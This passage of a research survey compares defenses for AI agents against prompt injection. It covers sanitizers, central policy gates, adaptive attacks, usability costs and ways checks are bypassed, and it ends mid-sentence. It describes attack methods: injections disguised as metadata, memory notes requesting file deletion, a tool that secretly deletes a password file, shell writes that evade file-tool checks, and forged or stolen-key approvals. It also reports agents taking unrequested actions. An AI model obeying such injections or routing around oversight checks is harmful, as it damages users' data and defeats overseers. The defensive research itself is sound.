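Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a much simpler defense called the Sanitizer, a language model that reads each tool result together with the user's request and rewrites the result without any suspected instructions. On a later version of AgentDojo with 949 cases, it reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero. This matched CaMeL's published rate, and the agent completed more of the users' tasks than CaMeL did. When the only defense was a second filter, which removed unnecessary private data from tool arguments, 18.2% of attacks succeeded.

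The Sanitizer also reduced the attack success rate from 56.1% to zero on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and from 68.8% to 16.3% on Agent Security Bench (ASB). These results are good evidence that sanitizers can stop known attacks, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks were too easy. Many of the injections had obvious features, such as special tags, and the Sanitizer's output was at least as certain when an injection was present as when the text was clean.

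They also found faults in the scoring. Some AgentDojo attacks replaced the contents of a bill that the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent could not do the user's task even if it ignored the attacker. ASB added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection when the agent had not chosen them. Without this, attack success against an undefended agent fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Shi and colleagues reported that Progent cut attack success on ASB from 70.3% to 3.9%, but much of the 70.3% may come from the same fault.

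The researchers then attacked the Sanitizer in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next only if the previous one failed. The standard attack never worked. The second stage disguised injections as ordinary metadata, sometimes next to a crude injection for the filter to find, and succeeded in 12.5% of cases. In the third stage, a model that knew about the defense rewrote the attack up to ten times, which brought the total to 30.0%. The total against PromptArmor, another filter that uses a language model, was 75.5%. The comparison did not include CaMeL, so it can't show how much better a central policy would have done against the same attacker.

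The Sanitizer is hard to count as evidence for scattered boundaries because its check is already in one place. Every tool result passes through the same filter with the same instructions. Its main differences from CaMeL are that a model makes the judgment and that the filter checks what the agent reads instead of what the agent does.

Using several filters on one route can also lower the success rate of fixed attacks. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a content filter cut attack success from 73.2% to 41.0%. Adding prompts that marked the boundary between instructions and data reduced it to 23.4%, and the full set of defenses to 8.7%. Most of the attacks that still worked were the more sophisticated ones, which an attacker who could choose would use first.

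### Sanitizers in a group of agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested defenses on six agents that analyze financial documents together. They used 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each, and for each kind reported the highest success rate among three older models. Four defenses together reduced overall injection success from 31.2% to 4.2%. One signs every message and records which agents contributed to it, another sanitizes text at every agent's boundary, a third limits each agent to the tools for its role, and the fourth looks for unusual patterns of communication.

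The right-hand column below averages their results over the 14 kinds of attack:

| Defense | Attacks through tool results | All attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the agents' prompts only | 43% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 43% | 21.0% |
| Sanitizing | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| Tool limits | 34% | 26.1% |
| Detection of unusual communication | 38% | 21.7% |
| All four | 4.6% | 3.2% |

The average of 3.2% for the full set doesn't match the 4.2% that Paul and Nandy report, though the difference hardly affects the comparison. Sanitizing alone achieved almost half of the total reduction, more than any other single defense. The four separate reductions add up to 38 percentage points, but the combined reduction is only 27 or 28, so some defenses must be stopping the same attacks and sanitizing can't be assigned an exact share.

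The tool limits are the closest of the four to a central gate, since fixed rules outside the models enforce them. No agent used a tool outside its role, yet the overall attack success rate fell only to about 26%. An attacker can still misuse a permitted tool or corrupt an agent's answer. More precise rules, such as limits on who may receive money, might have stopped more attacks, but the study did not test them.

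The benefit of signing is harder to explain, because a signature can stop an outsider from forging a message, but a hijacked agent might sign its own poisoned reply. Paul and Nandy did not rewrite their attacks to get around the four defenses, and warn that adaptive attackers may do better.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) provides further evidence for local checks. On ASB, attacks succeeded in 15.0% of cases when guards inspected the inputs, tool calls and tool results of individual agents, and in 36.6% with only model-based checks on the whole system's tasks and roles. For attacks that used false messages to convince an agent its task was complete, the rates were 17.0% and 63.2%. The local guards could catch hostile text before an agent read it. However, they also checked for different things than the system-level checks did, so their position may not explain the lower rates.

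### When the attacker knows the defense

The twelve defenses mentioned earlier that adaptive attacks broke, most at over 90% success, relied on the model or on filtering its text. Narisetty and colleagues warned that the good scores of central designs also came mostly from fixed attacks. In June 2026 they therefore tested Progent again, on a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the whole test three times:

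| Setting | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack was designed to get the model that writes Progent's rules to add a permission for the attacker's action, by describing that action as a necessary step the user had already authorized. On average, it did slightly worse than the standard attack, succeeding 13 times over the three runs compared with 17, though these counts are small. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording also made the agent less likely to obey.

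According to the paper, this result is consistent with outside enforcement being harder to defeat, but does not establish it. The test covered one defense on one weak model, with a single handmade attack. It did not include an attack that uses only permitted tools or one that exploits access to the model's internals. The workspace tasks also provide no evidence about Progent, because the undefended model already ignored every injection in them.

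Shi and colleagues had tested Progent themselves with three adaptive attacks, including one that searched automatically for effective attack texts. Narisetty and colleagues reported success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2%. The two studies are encouraging, but Progent has not been attacked as broadly as the twelve defenses that failed.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) examined both defensive prompts and enforcement outside the model. An October revision corrected several claims in the original August version. In the tests, an attacker plants a note in the agent's memory asking it to delete files. Against the strongest defensive prompt for GPT-4.1-mini, an automated attacker needed no more than 50 queries to find a note that always worked, without seeing the prompt. A similar attacker failed against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries.

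The note's wording also had a large effect. GPT-5.5 never called the deletion tool when the note had alarming headings about system authority, but called it in 84% of trials when the note calmly requested routine maintenance. A model can evidently learn to reject requests written in a particular style without reliably checking whether they are authorized.

The outside monitor verifies a cryptographic signature on each memory record and requires a permission token for each deletion. In Leong's 1,350 sandbox trials, it rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records, and no file outside a token's permitted folder was lost. The agents tried 83 times to delete something outside that folder. In 34 of those attempts, the path went through a symbolic link, a kind of trick Janus also had to handle. A simpler check of the path's text would have allowed those 34.

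But when a validly signed record contained the attacker's request, an agent with a valid token deleted files inside the permitted folder in 31 of 42 trials. The signature established where the record came from, not whether the user wanted the deletion. Leong describes the sandbox experiment as a test of whether the checks work correctly, not an estimate of how well they resist an adaptive attacker. The defensive prompts faced different attacks, so their success rates can't be compared directly with the monitor's.

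The measured success rate can depend on what counts as a successful attack. In another set of 14,294 trials, Leong found an average success rate of 1.21% when counting only deletions that named the protected folder or something inside it. The rate rose to 12.9% when deletions of a parent folder also counted, and to 20.2% when every deletion call counted.

### Tests on newer models

Some newer models resist the standard AgentDojo attack without an added defense. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), no attack succeeded against two 2026 models in 20 banking cases per model, so a gateway outside the agent could not lower the success rate further. With 20 cases, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. The gateway did block seven tool calls that served the attacker, while marking untrusted text raised the number of successful attacks on one model from zero to two in 20.

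*AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead of using a fixed set. Against an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the standard attack succeeded in less than 10% of cases, and a filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero. The generated attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases despite the filter, which was higher than the standard attack's success rate without it. In banking tests on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated attacks worked in 66.7% of the most open-ended tasks but only 13.9% of the fully specified ones. An attacker can influence more when the user asks the agent to pay whatever is on an invoice than when the user states the account and amount.

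Kurakin and colleagues' automated attacks showed that a strong attacker can still get past current models' own resistance. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) instead injected instructions while the agent was planning, using tasks from AgentDojo. Its enforcement system reduced the combined attack rate for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku from 47.3% to 2.5%, but the rate for Grok-4 fell only from 76.8% to 47.3%. The Grok-4 result, which the paper treats as an anomaly, is a good reason not to assume that a defense's score on one model will hold for another.

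### Has anyone varied placement alone?

None of these experiments compares how often attacks succeed when the same rules run in one central gate versus separately in each tool. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent use fixed code to enforce a policy that the undefended agent lacks, while the sanitizers use a model or classifier to recognize hostile text. A difference in their results could therefore come from what the check forbids or how reliable it is, rather than from where it runs.

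Shi and colleagues describe using Progent in multi-agent systems with either one layer shared by the whole group or a separate layer for each agent. They tested only the shared layer, which they chose because all the agents worked for the same user. It stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Testing separate layers as well could have provided part of the comparison between central and scattered designs.

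Changing the rules that a central proxy enforces can greatly reduce failures. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* kept the agent, tasks and data the same and added protections to its proxy in stages. The first stage controlled access to whole records. Removing sensitive fields then cut the failure rate by another 9.9 percentage points. Masking whole fields and guarding writes cut it by 7.8 more, and masking patterns within visible text cut it by a further 11.5. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but these gains can't come from centralization because the proxy was central throughout.

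*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* also partly separates the effects of a gate from those of a sanitizer. Its gate allowed no unauthorized actions, even when the researchers replaced the original policy with a hand-written one that had no access to the correct answers. They then added a sanitizer, an observer that removed false claims of approval from messages in 97.2% of hijacked trials. With the gate providing the security, the sanitizer mainly helped the agents finish legitimate work.

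Two November 2026 studies come closer to isolating the effect of where checks are placed. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* applies the same policy at several places, including a wrapper around each tool, a network proxy and a hook that runs before a coding agent's tool calls. It tests whether the decisions and records agree across these places, but not how many attacks succeed. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* moves the agent into an isolated part of an operating system, first with access to every tool and then with only the tools the task needs. This separates the effect of isolating the agent from the effect of limiting its tools, but doesn't compare one central gate with many scattered ones.

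Moving a check can also change the information it receives. *guardscope* (2026) notes that a gateway receives the full details of a tool request but misses network connections that the agent's code opens directly. A fair comparison would have to give the central and local checks the same information, or report how much of the difference in results comes from the information available to each.

Current evidence favors fixed rules on actions over filters that try to recognize an injection, especially against adaptive attackers, but it doesn't show that one gate is safer than the same rules in every tool. If the payment tool and a central gate both use the supplier list correctly, both will reject the false account number. Their results differ when a programmer forgets the check or one copy of the list is out of date. AgentDojo can't measure how often these mistakes happen, because its tools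 are already written and the researchers install each defense themselves. A useful experiment would have several teams extend the same agent, some with local checks and others with a central gate, and then attack every version.

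## What does centralizing cost in usefulness, time and policy writing?

In the tests by Costa and colleagues, the planner that could never open hidden values stopped every attack. Averaged over AgentDojo's four settings, however, it completed only 46.5% of the users' tasks, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary planner.

### When the steps depend on the email

Suppose a user writes "do what Anna's email asks". Anna might want a meeting, a file or a payment, so the planner can't choose a tool without reading the email. "Forward Anna's email to Ben" is easier because the same two steps are right whatever the email contains, and the planner can pass the text on under a variable name.

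Costa and colleagues define the difference precisely. Let D be the possible contents of the mailbox and other data, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the contents are d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every d:

⋂_{d ∈ D} S(d) ≠ ∅

A request to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague is also data-independent, although a quarantined model has to write the summary. The researchers sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks this way:

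| Setting | Fixed steps | Fixed steps, but a model must read the data | Steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

Paying the emailed invoice belongs in the middle column, because the agent always fetches the email, pays and replies. Many banking tasks in the last column tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In these tasks, the user wants the same behavior that a prompt injection exploits, so a policy that blocks the injection will also block the task or interrupt the user.

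### How many tasks the central designs lose

With GPT-4o and no attacks, these were the completion rates:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary planner with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

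Policy checks cut the ordinary planner's average from 84% to 42%, because one untrusted message can block every later action. FIDES recovers some of the loss by hiding such messages in variables, and averages 50%. It does worse in the travel setting. Many tools there are allowed to run after the agent has read untrusted text, so hiding the text gains little, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel result rose from 41% to 68%. Better models should recover more of the loss, but a task like "do what the email asks" will still depend on what the email says.

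The policies in this test did not check tool arguments. Such a policy would let the planner send the invoice's false account number to the bank if the planner had decided to pay without reading the email. A policy strict enough to stop that payment would probably make the agent fail more tasks.

CaMeL's own paper gives a much smaller loss, with 77% of AgentDojo's tasks completed against 84% for an undefended agent. Other researchers have measured larger ones. Chen and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 30.0% of ordinary tasks. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran it on 15 open models, most of them small, and it completed 24.9% compared with 59.4% for the undefended agents. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, used the larger Kimi-K2.5 and broke down the results by setting, with attacks present:

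| Setting | Undefended | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 94.8% | 56.8% |
| Travel | 82.1% | 4.3% |
| Banking | 81.3% | 62.5% |
| Slack | 71.4% | 42.9% |

Some of the loss comes from programming errors. CaMeL's planner has to write a program that runs, and Xu and colleagues found that eight of their 15 models failed to do this in more than 15% of runs. One model failed in 68% of runs because it returned no code. Within the Gemma 4 family, the failure rate fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger.

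Programming errors and data-dependent tasks don't easily explain the travel result, though. Nine in ten travel tasks have fixed steps, yet CaMeL with Kimi-K2.5 completed none of them even without attacks. This may be partly due to how the researchers adapted CaMeL to the model, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues also had trouble reproducing CaMeL's published results. The 77% is probably a fair estimate for a model that suits the design, but a developer shouldn't expect it from just any model.

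The basic loss is clearest on AgentDyn, a set of 60 longer tasks in which web pages and files often contain instructions the agent needs. For example, a website may require a verification code before the agent can continue. In Zhang and Lu's tests without attacks, CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of five models.

Xu and colleagues' CapLite doesn't need the model to write code. Before the agent reads any tool results, the planner must list every action that changes something. Fixed code then permits only recipients, amounts and other important values that appear in the user's request or that the user confirms. No attack succeeded in 13,935 runs, but CapLite completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. In 43% of its failures, the planner had left out an action the task needed. CapLite would also have to ask the user to confirm the invoice's account number, since the request doesn't contain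 it.

### Letting relevant text in

ATrust tries to recover the lost tasks by widening what the agent trusts as it works. At first, the agent trusts only the user's request. After each tool call, a small trained model splits the result into pieces and marks each as related or unrelated to the task. ATrust condenses the related pieces and adds them to the trusted material, which it uses to judge the next result.

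With GPT-4o, this agent completed 63.3% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 53.3% for the undefended agent. The attack success rate fell from 37.8% to 4.4%. Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, this agent used only 9–16% more tokens than the undefended one.

ATrust gives up the guarantee in exchange, because a model decides what to trust and an attacker can write text to influence that decision. Zhang and Lu tested such attacks with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Attack success rose from 3.6% to 12.1% when they added one sentence calling the information sources "trusted and useful", and to 8.3% when they used an automated search for better wording instead. When they replaced the trained model with an ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 23.7% of the standard attacks succeeded, so the protection depends heavily on the training.

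Relevance is also a poor test for the false account number, because the account number is what the agent needs from the invoice. ATrust would quite likely admit the false number and then use it to judge later text. ATrust is in effect a sanitizer that remembers what it has admitted, and it has no fixed rule like CaMeL's about where a payee may come from.

### Model cost and running time

Xu and colleagues measured 93,700 tokens per run for CaMeL, about 3.3 times the undefended agent's 28,000. Part of the difference comes from CaMeL making up to ten attempts to repair a faulty program. Chen and colleagues measured a ratio of 4.86. CapLite used only 17,100 tokens, fewer than the undefended agent, so a central boundary doesn't have to increase token use.

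The dollar cost is small for short office tasks. Kolluri and colleagues roughly estimate that an AgentDojo task with GPT-4o cost 0.4–1.1 cents for an ordinary planner with labels, 1.5–3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9–6.3 cents for Prudentia, their extension of FIDES. They had not tried to reduce these costs. Agents that operate a desktop cost more. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), 17 such tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL, with up to five attempts per task. Adding a check for spoofed parts of the page raised the total to $11.57.

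Centralizing can increase an agent's running time by a larger factor than its bill. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL took between ten and a hundred times as long as an undefended agent, while small classifiers added almost no delay. Users will notice waiting minutes for an answer, though they may not notice paying two extra cents.

The policy check itself causes very little of this delay. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a broker, a program that checks an agent's permissions before each tool call. One decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. A check by the guard model in their company's commercial product takes about 190 milliseconds, roughly 73,000 times as long. The broker was a prototype of about 160 lines that handled simplified actions with no live model, and a broker on another server would add network time. Even so, the delay would be small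 compared with a one-second model call. Dantuluri and Sundi expect the main burden to be running the broker and the system that issues identities to agents.

### How often the agent has to ask

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of completion rates are unfair to central designs. The undefended agent in such a test acts without asking anyone, whereas many real agents ask the user before every consequential action. An agent with labels needs to ask only when an action fails the policy. They therefore measured the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals:

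TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, they got these results:

| Agent | Approvals, all completed tasks | Completed with no approvals | Completed with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Ordinary planner with labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

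Besides letting the user endorse a whole email at once, Prudentia reduces the number of approvals by requiring its planner to explain why it needs to open any untrusted text and list the tool calls it intends to make afterwards. This requires a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and it completed fewer tasks than FIDES without any approvals.

The security of all four agents assumes that the user will notice and refuse a malicious action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action still approved 40%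 of the unrequested ones, and spent about eight seconds per action.

Another group set rules in advance for four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but with setup time included, the saving was about 13 seconds, which could have been due to chance.

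Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment, which weakens the comparison. The study recorded only choices and time, so it can't show how many people approved a prompt without reading it. Some approvals were sensible, since few people would mind an assistant calling the airport to confirm a flight. But a payment to a supplier the user expects to pay looks more reasonable than an unrequested lounge pass, and the user would have to spot one wrong number to reject it. The completion rate with no approvals is the safest figure to rely on because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

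### Who writes the rules, and how well

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agents. As of April 2026, 14 of them let people specify policies, but none let users label data as trusted or untrusted. Formal policy languages are too hard for most users, so products often accept rules in plain English that the model is supposed to follow. These rules are easy to write, but they rely on the model for enforcement, and an injection can mislead the model.

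The number of rules depends on the design. CaMeL has 28 policies for AgentDojo. FIDES uses three general ones, but someone has to assign them to tools and label the data that the tools return. CapLite derives its policy from the names, descriptions and parameters of AgentDojo's 74 tools. It blocks any tool whose verb it doesn't recognize, so an unusual name reduces usefulness without creating a vulnerability.

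Having a model write the rules saves labor but introduces errors that are hard to see. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) gives the example of a policy about "the assigned nurse" that became a rule about anyone with the role of nurse. A condition on who owned an item was missing from 60% of the generated rules that needed one, and a condition on the item's status was missing from 44%. The rules were valid code and ran normally, so no error message would have revealed the omissions. A policy for the invoice could go wrong the same way if "pay suppliers on my list" became "pay suppliers".

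Generated rules can also be both too loose and too strict. When Xu and colleagues had each of their 15 models write its own Progent policies, 676 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. Most of these models were small, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a leading model's rules would work.

People also make mistakes when they write policies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which one model turns written instructions into formal rules and another critiques the rules. On a medical benchmark, the system's rules covered substantially more of the instructions than hand-coded rules from earlier work.

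A sensible compromise is for a model to draft rules and a person to approve them. In *ActGov* (2026), a model revises its drafts, using records of ordinary tasks to find rules that are too strict and records of successful attacks to find missing ones. The rules must then pass formal checks and an administrator's review. But formal checks test only the requirements someone has stated. *ToolGuardian* (2026) therefore recommends test scenarios by independent writers and mutation tests, which deliberately alter a rule to see whether any test fails. A team would have to repeat much of this work whenever it adds a tool.

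### The upkeep of local checks

Local checks can add little overhead. *The Price of Safety* (2026) measured several checks on an agent's memory when no attack was present. A sanitizer and a check on where memories came from used no extra tokens and changed accuracy by less than two points.

Stacking checks reduces usefulness further. Chen and colleagues tested 13 pairs of defenses, each combining a text filter with a restriction on tools or actions. On average, a pair's completion rate was 16% lower than that of its better component alone. The pair that completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks used 60% as many tokens as the undefended agent. It completed more tasks with fewer tokens than CaMeL did in the same study, but it offers no guarantee against an attack designed for it.

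These figures cover only running the checks. The larger burden of a scattered boundary is probably the work of keeping many checks correct. Researchers seldom measure that work, but OpenClaw's records give some idea of it. The 217 later advisories in the ClawAudit study span 45 days, or nearly five a day. A programmer who spent five minutes on each of OpenClaw's 3,473 Semgrep warnings, most of them probably false alarms, would need about 290 hours.

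A central policy would also have needed changes as OpenClaw gained tools and settings. The claim that one policy takes less time to maintain than many checks is plausible but untested, because nobody has recorded the hours spent maintaining either in comparable agents.

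## What happens when the central component is bypassed, wrong or dishonest?

The usual objection to a central boundary is that it is a single point of failure, so if it fails, everyone loses their protection. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that one large organization runs between its software and several model providers, and concedes this point. The gateway holds the credentials for every provider, which makes it a valuable target.

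A central check can fail in three largely unrelated ways: an action may bypass it, it may give the wrong answer, or its owner may cheat. A small, verified check is no help if a script can go around it, and closing every route around it still leaves its owner able to lie.

### A tool with a hidden effect

In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) gave a coding agent a malicious tool called `validate_patch`. The tool checks a proposed code change, as described, and then deletes a system file that holds group passwords. A gate on tool calls receives only a harmless-looking request to validate a patch, because the deletion happens inside the tool. One existing defense had no rule that matched the call, and two others examined the conversation and found nothing wrong. A fourth monitored the operating system and detected the deletion, but killed the process only after the file was gone.

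An agent can bypass an access check even when no tool is malicious. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined three deployed coding agents and found that the access checks were in individual tools, so if the file tool refuses to write to a file, the agent can write to it through the shell instead.

*guardscope* lists 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect and works out which ones a check would cover from each of several positions. A gateway in front of the agent's remote tools covers only one path for certain. The permission system in the agent's own program covers five, and a monitor in the operating system's kernel could cover 13. Even combined, the positions outside the kernel would miss five paths, including background processes and jobs sent to a scheduler.

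These figures come mostly from analysis, since the tests covered only four of the 15 paths, and the 13 is an upper limit. The tests used the kernel monitor described in *ActPlane* (2026). It missed eight of 15 actions, including all seven tool calls. Like Linux's security hooks, it can check an operation only where someone has placed a hook.

### Holding effects at the edge of a virtual machine

A defender of central boundaries can reply that these gates were in the wrong place. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole agent, including its tools and any script it writes, inside a small virtual machine. The machine's three channels to the outside lead to the user's working files, the network and the user's terminal. The monitor runs on the host computer, outside the agent's reach. If `validate_patch` deleted one of the user's working files, the monitor would receive a file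 operation, just as it would from an ordinary delete command. Deleting a system file would damage only the virtual machine.

Some effects look the same whether they belong to the task or to an attack. Suppose a web guide tells an agent to install a commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code, as many legitimate guides do. KAIROS delays its decision, applies the change to a copy of the files that only the agent can reach, and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy refuses that request, and the attempt is good evidence for discarding the hook as well.

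How KAIROS holds an effect depends on what the agent needs next:

| Effect | What KAIROS does while the decision is open |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | Applies the change to a private copy |
| Sending a request that changes something elsewhere | Holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Fetching content the agent needs | Makes the agent wait, and decides before sending the request |

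KAIROS applies fixed rules first. It refuses anything an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a recipient or an address, came from a source the operator trusts, and if the destination is allowed to receive the data. Everything else goes to a "decision oracle", which can be a person but in the tests was a separate language model without tools. The oracle can release a held effect, but it can't overturn a rule's refusal.

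The design guarantees that every effect passes the monitor, and that no effect becomes irreversible or visible outside unless the monitor releases it. This assumes that the host and monitor work correctly, that no other channel exists, and that the company hosting the model does not help the attacker, because KAIROS releases all traffic to that company. The guarantee does not extend to releasing the right effects, so Hempel and colleagues measured that separately:

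| Benchmark | Attack success, without and with KAIROS | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with KAIROS |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, with longer open-ended tasks | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, with adaptive attacks | 52.4%, 8.8% | 66.7%, 65.3% |

Each configuration was run once, and the undefended figures for AgentDyn and AutoDojo came from those benchmarks' publishers. In another AgentDojo test, the monitor simply refused whatever the policy could not clear. Attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The fixed rules therefore provide most of the security, while holding effects and consulting the oracle let the agent complete more ordinary tasks. In the same tests, CaMeL let through 0.2% of attacks and completed 38.0% of ordinary tasks.

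Holding back effects causes problems when later steps depend on them. On AgentDyn under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of tasks with KAIROS and 55.5% without it.

### What the monitor no longer knows

A gate on tool calls receives the tool's name and the role of each argument, while a monitor at the edge of the machine receives a file path or web address and some data. *Tether* (2026) illustrates the difference with a rule against uploading a copy of a certain data file. The rule is precise when the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files. With a general shell tool, each event is a single command string, and the rule can only approximate what its author meant. A sandbox has even less information. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) notes that a guard before the call receives the text of a shell command, but the sandbox works only with folders and network access.

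Hempel and colleagues call this the "semantic gap" and acknowledge that the oracle has to decide whatever the rules cannot express, but their tests don't measure the gap. The benchmarks use simulated tools, so there was no machine boundary to monitor. The researchers instead fed the tool calls to KAIROS through an adapter, which supplied the tool names and arguments that the real boundary would lack. The 2.7% is therefore good evidence for the policy and the oracle together, but little evidence of how well they would work with only files and network requests to examine.

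Like Progent, KAIROS can't follow a value through the model. It compares the text of each outgoing value with the values it has recorded from trusted or sensitive sources, so it may not recognize a secret that the agent has encoded.

In the invoice example, the operator could declare the user's supplier list a trusted source. The real account number would match the list, and the payment would go ahead. The false number would not match, so KAIROS would hold the payment and have the oracle check whether it fits the request to pay this morning's invoice. The oracle is a model and could easily approve it. The adaptive attacks that still worked against KAIROS targeted tasks like this one, where the user tells the agent to act on a document. An explicit rule against paying accounts outside the list would block the payment without relying on the oracle.

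Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer pauses system calls before the kernel performs them. To supply context that the calls themselves lack, it has a language model judge each unfamiliar call using the user's task, the tool's description and the agent's stated reason for calling the tool. The less necessary an operation looks, the more certain the model must be that it is safe. Across 340 attacks on coding agents, AgentBouncer cut the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, but it added 47 seconds to each ordinary task.

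This context is only partly reliable, because a hijacked agent writes its own reasons. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests of deployed agents, where a model that monitored permissions received text the agent controlled. AgentBouncer must also avoid the check-to-use races that affected Janus.

### How big is too big to verify?

A central component that cannot be bypassed can still be wrong, and then every route behind it is exposed. In OpenClaw, the central gateway had more known flaws than any other part. The standard response is Anderson's third condition, that the central component must be small enough to verify. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise recommends minimal, purpose-built components.

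Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTKERNEL*, propose a much larger central component, which they have not yet tested in experiments. It is an operating system layer for agents with four parts. One establishes each agent's identity, another filters incoming text, a third labels what goes into memory, and the last controls actions down to the level of system calls. The stated trusted computing base includes a registry of agents, the agent kernel, three adapters, part of the host's own kernel and the cryptography.

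That list leaves out two language models, one that screens incoming text for attacks and one that judges whether an unclear action fits the user's goal. Zou and colleagues later place both inside the trusted base when they discuss the design's limitations, because the models' decisions directly affect what reaches the agent and what it may do. They acknowledge that the base is large and varied, and ask whether the second model could be removed.

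A central component is impossible to verify if its security claim depends on a model's judgment, even if the surrounding program is tiny. OpenSSH's privileged code is long, but a reviewer can work out what each line should do. There is no comparable standard of correctness for a classifier that reads ordinary English.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) keeps models and classifiers outside the trusted base and uses fixed code to enforce the policy's decisions. This arrangement is better, but only if the fixed code can still block a dangerous action that a classifier calls harmless. Otherwise, the classifier is part of the trusted base, even if the design places it outside. One way to check is to assume the model always gives the worst possible answer. In KAIROS, an oracle that approved everything could release any held effect, including the payment to the attacker, but it could not bypass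 the monitor or release what a rule forbids.

*Agenra* has a small, verified core, but it separates the agent from the monitor by the identity of Python objects. This does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so an agent that could run its own code in the same process might be able to tamper with the monitor.

Zou and colleagues give two reasons why one mistake in their system should not open everything. First, permissions from different sources can only narrow one another:

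S_effective = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

Here each S is the set of actions that one source allows. If the user permits payments to listed suppliers and a careless operator permits payments to anyone, the agent can still pay only listed suppliers. This protects against a policy that is too loose, as long as another policy is tight enough and the code that combines them works.

The second reason is that each part checks the claims it receives from the part before it. Zou and colleagues argue that identity, filtering, memory and action control need different methods, so a single policy engine would do all of them worse. But a later check catches an earlier error only if it has the right information. Suppose the memory part wrongly labels the false account number as trusted. The action part compares that label with the payment tool's declared limits, which allow it to pay an account. The payment then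 goes through unless another rule restricts the recipient.

### Checking permission again after a forged approval

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* tested what happens when one checker fails completely. In its pipeline of agents, a validator approves actions and an executor performs them. For one attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a routine that forged an approval for every task. The executor then carried out all of the unsafe tasks when its own checks were switched off, and none when they were on.

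The 100% failure rate without the executor's checks was certain in advance, since the fake validator approved everything and nothing else stood in the way. A further test, which separated the executor's two checks, is more informative. The attacker in this test had stolen the key for signing approvals:

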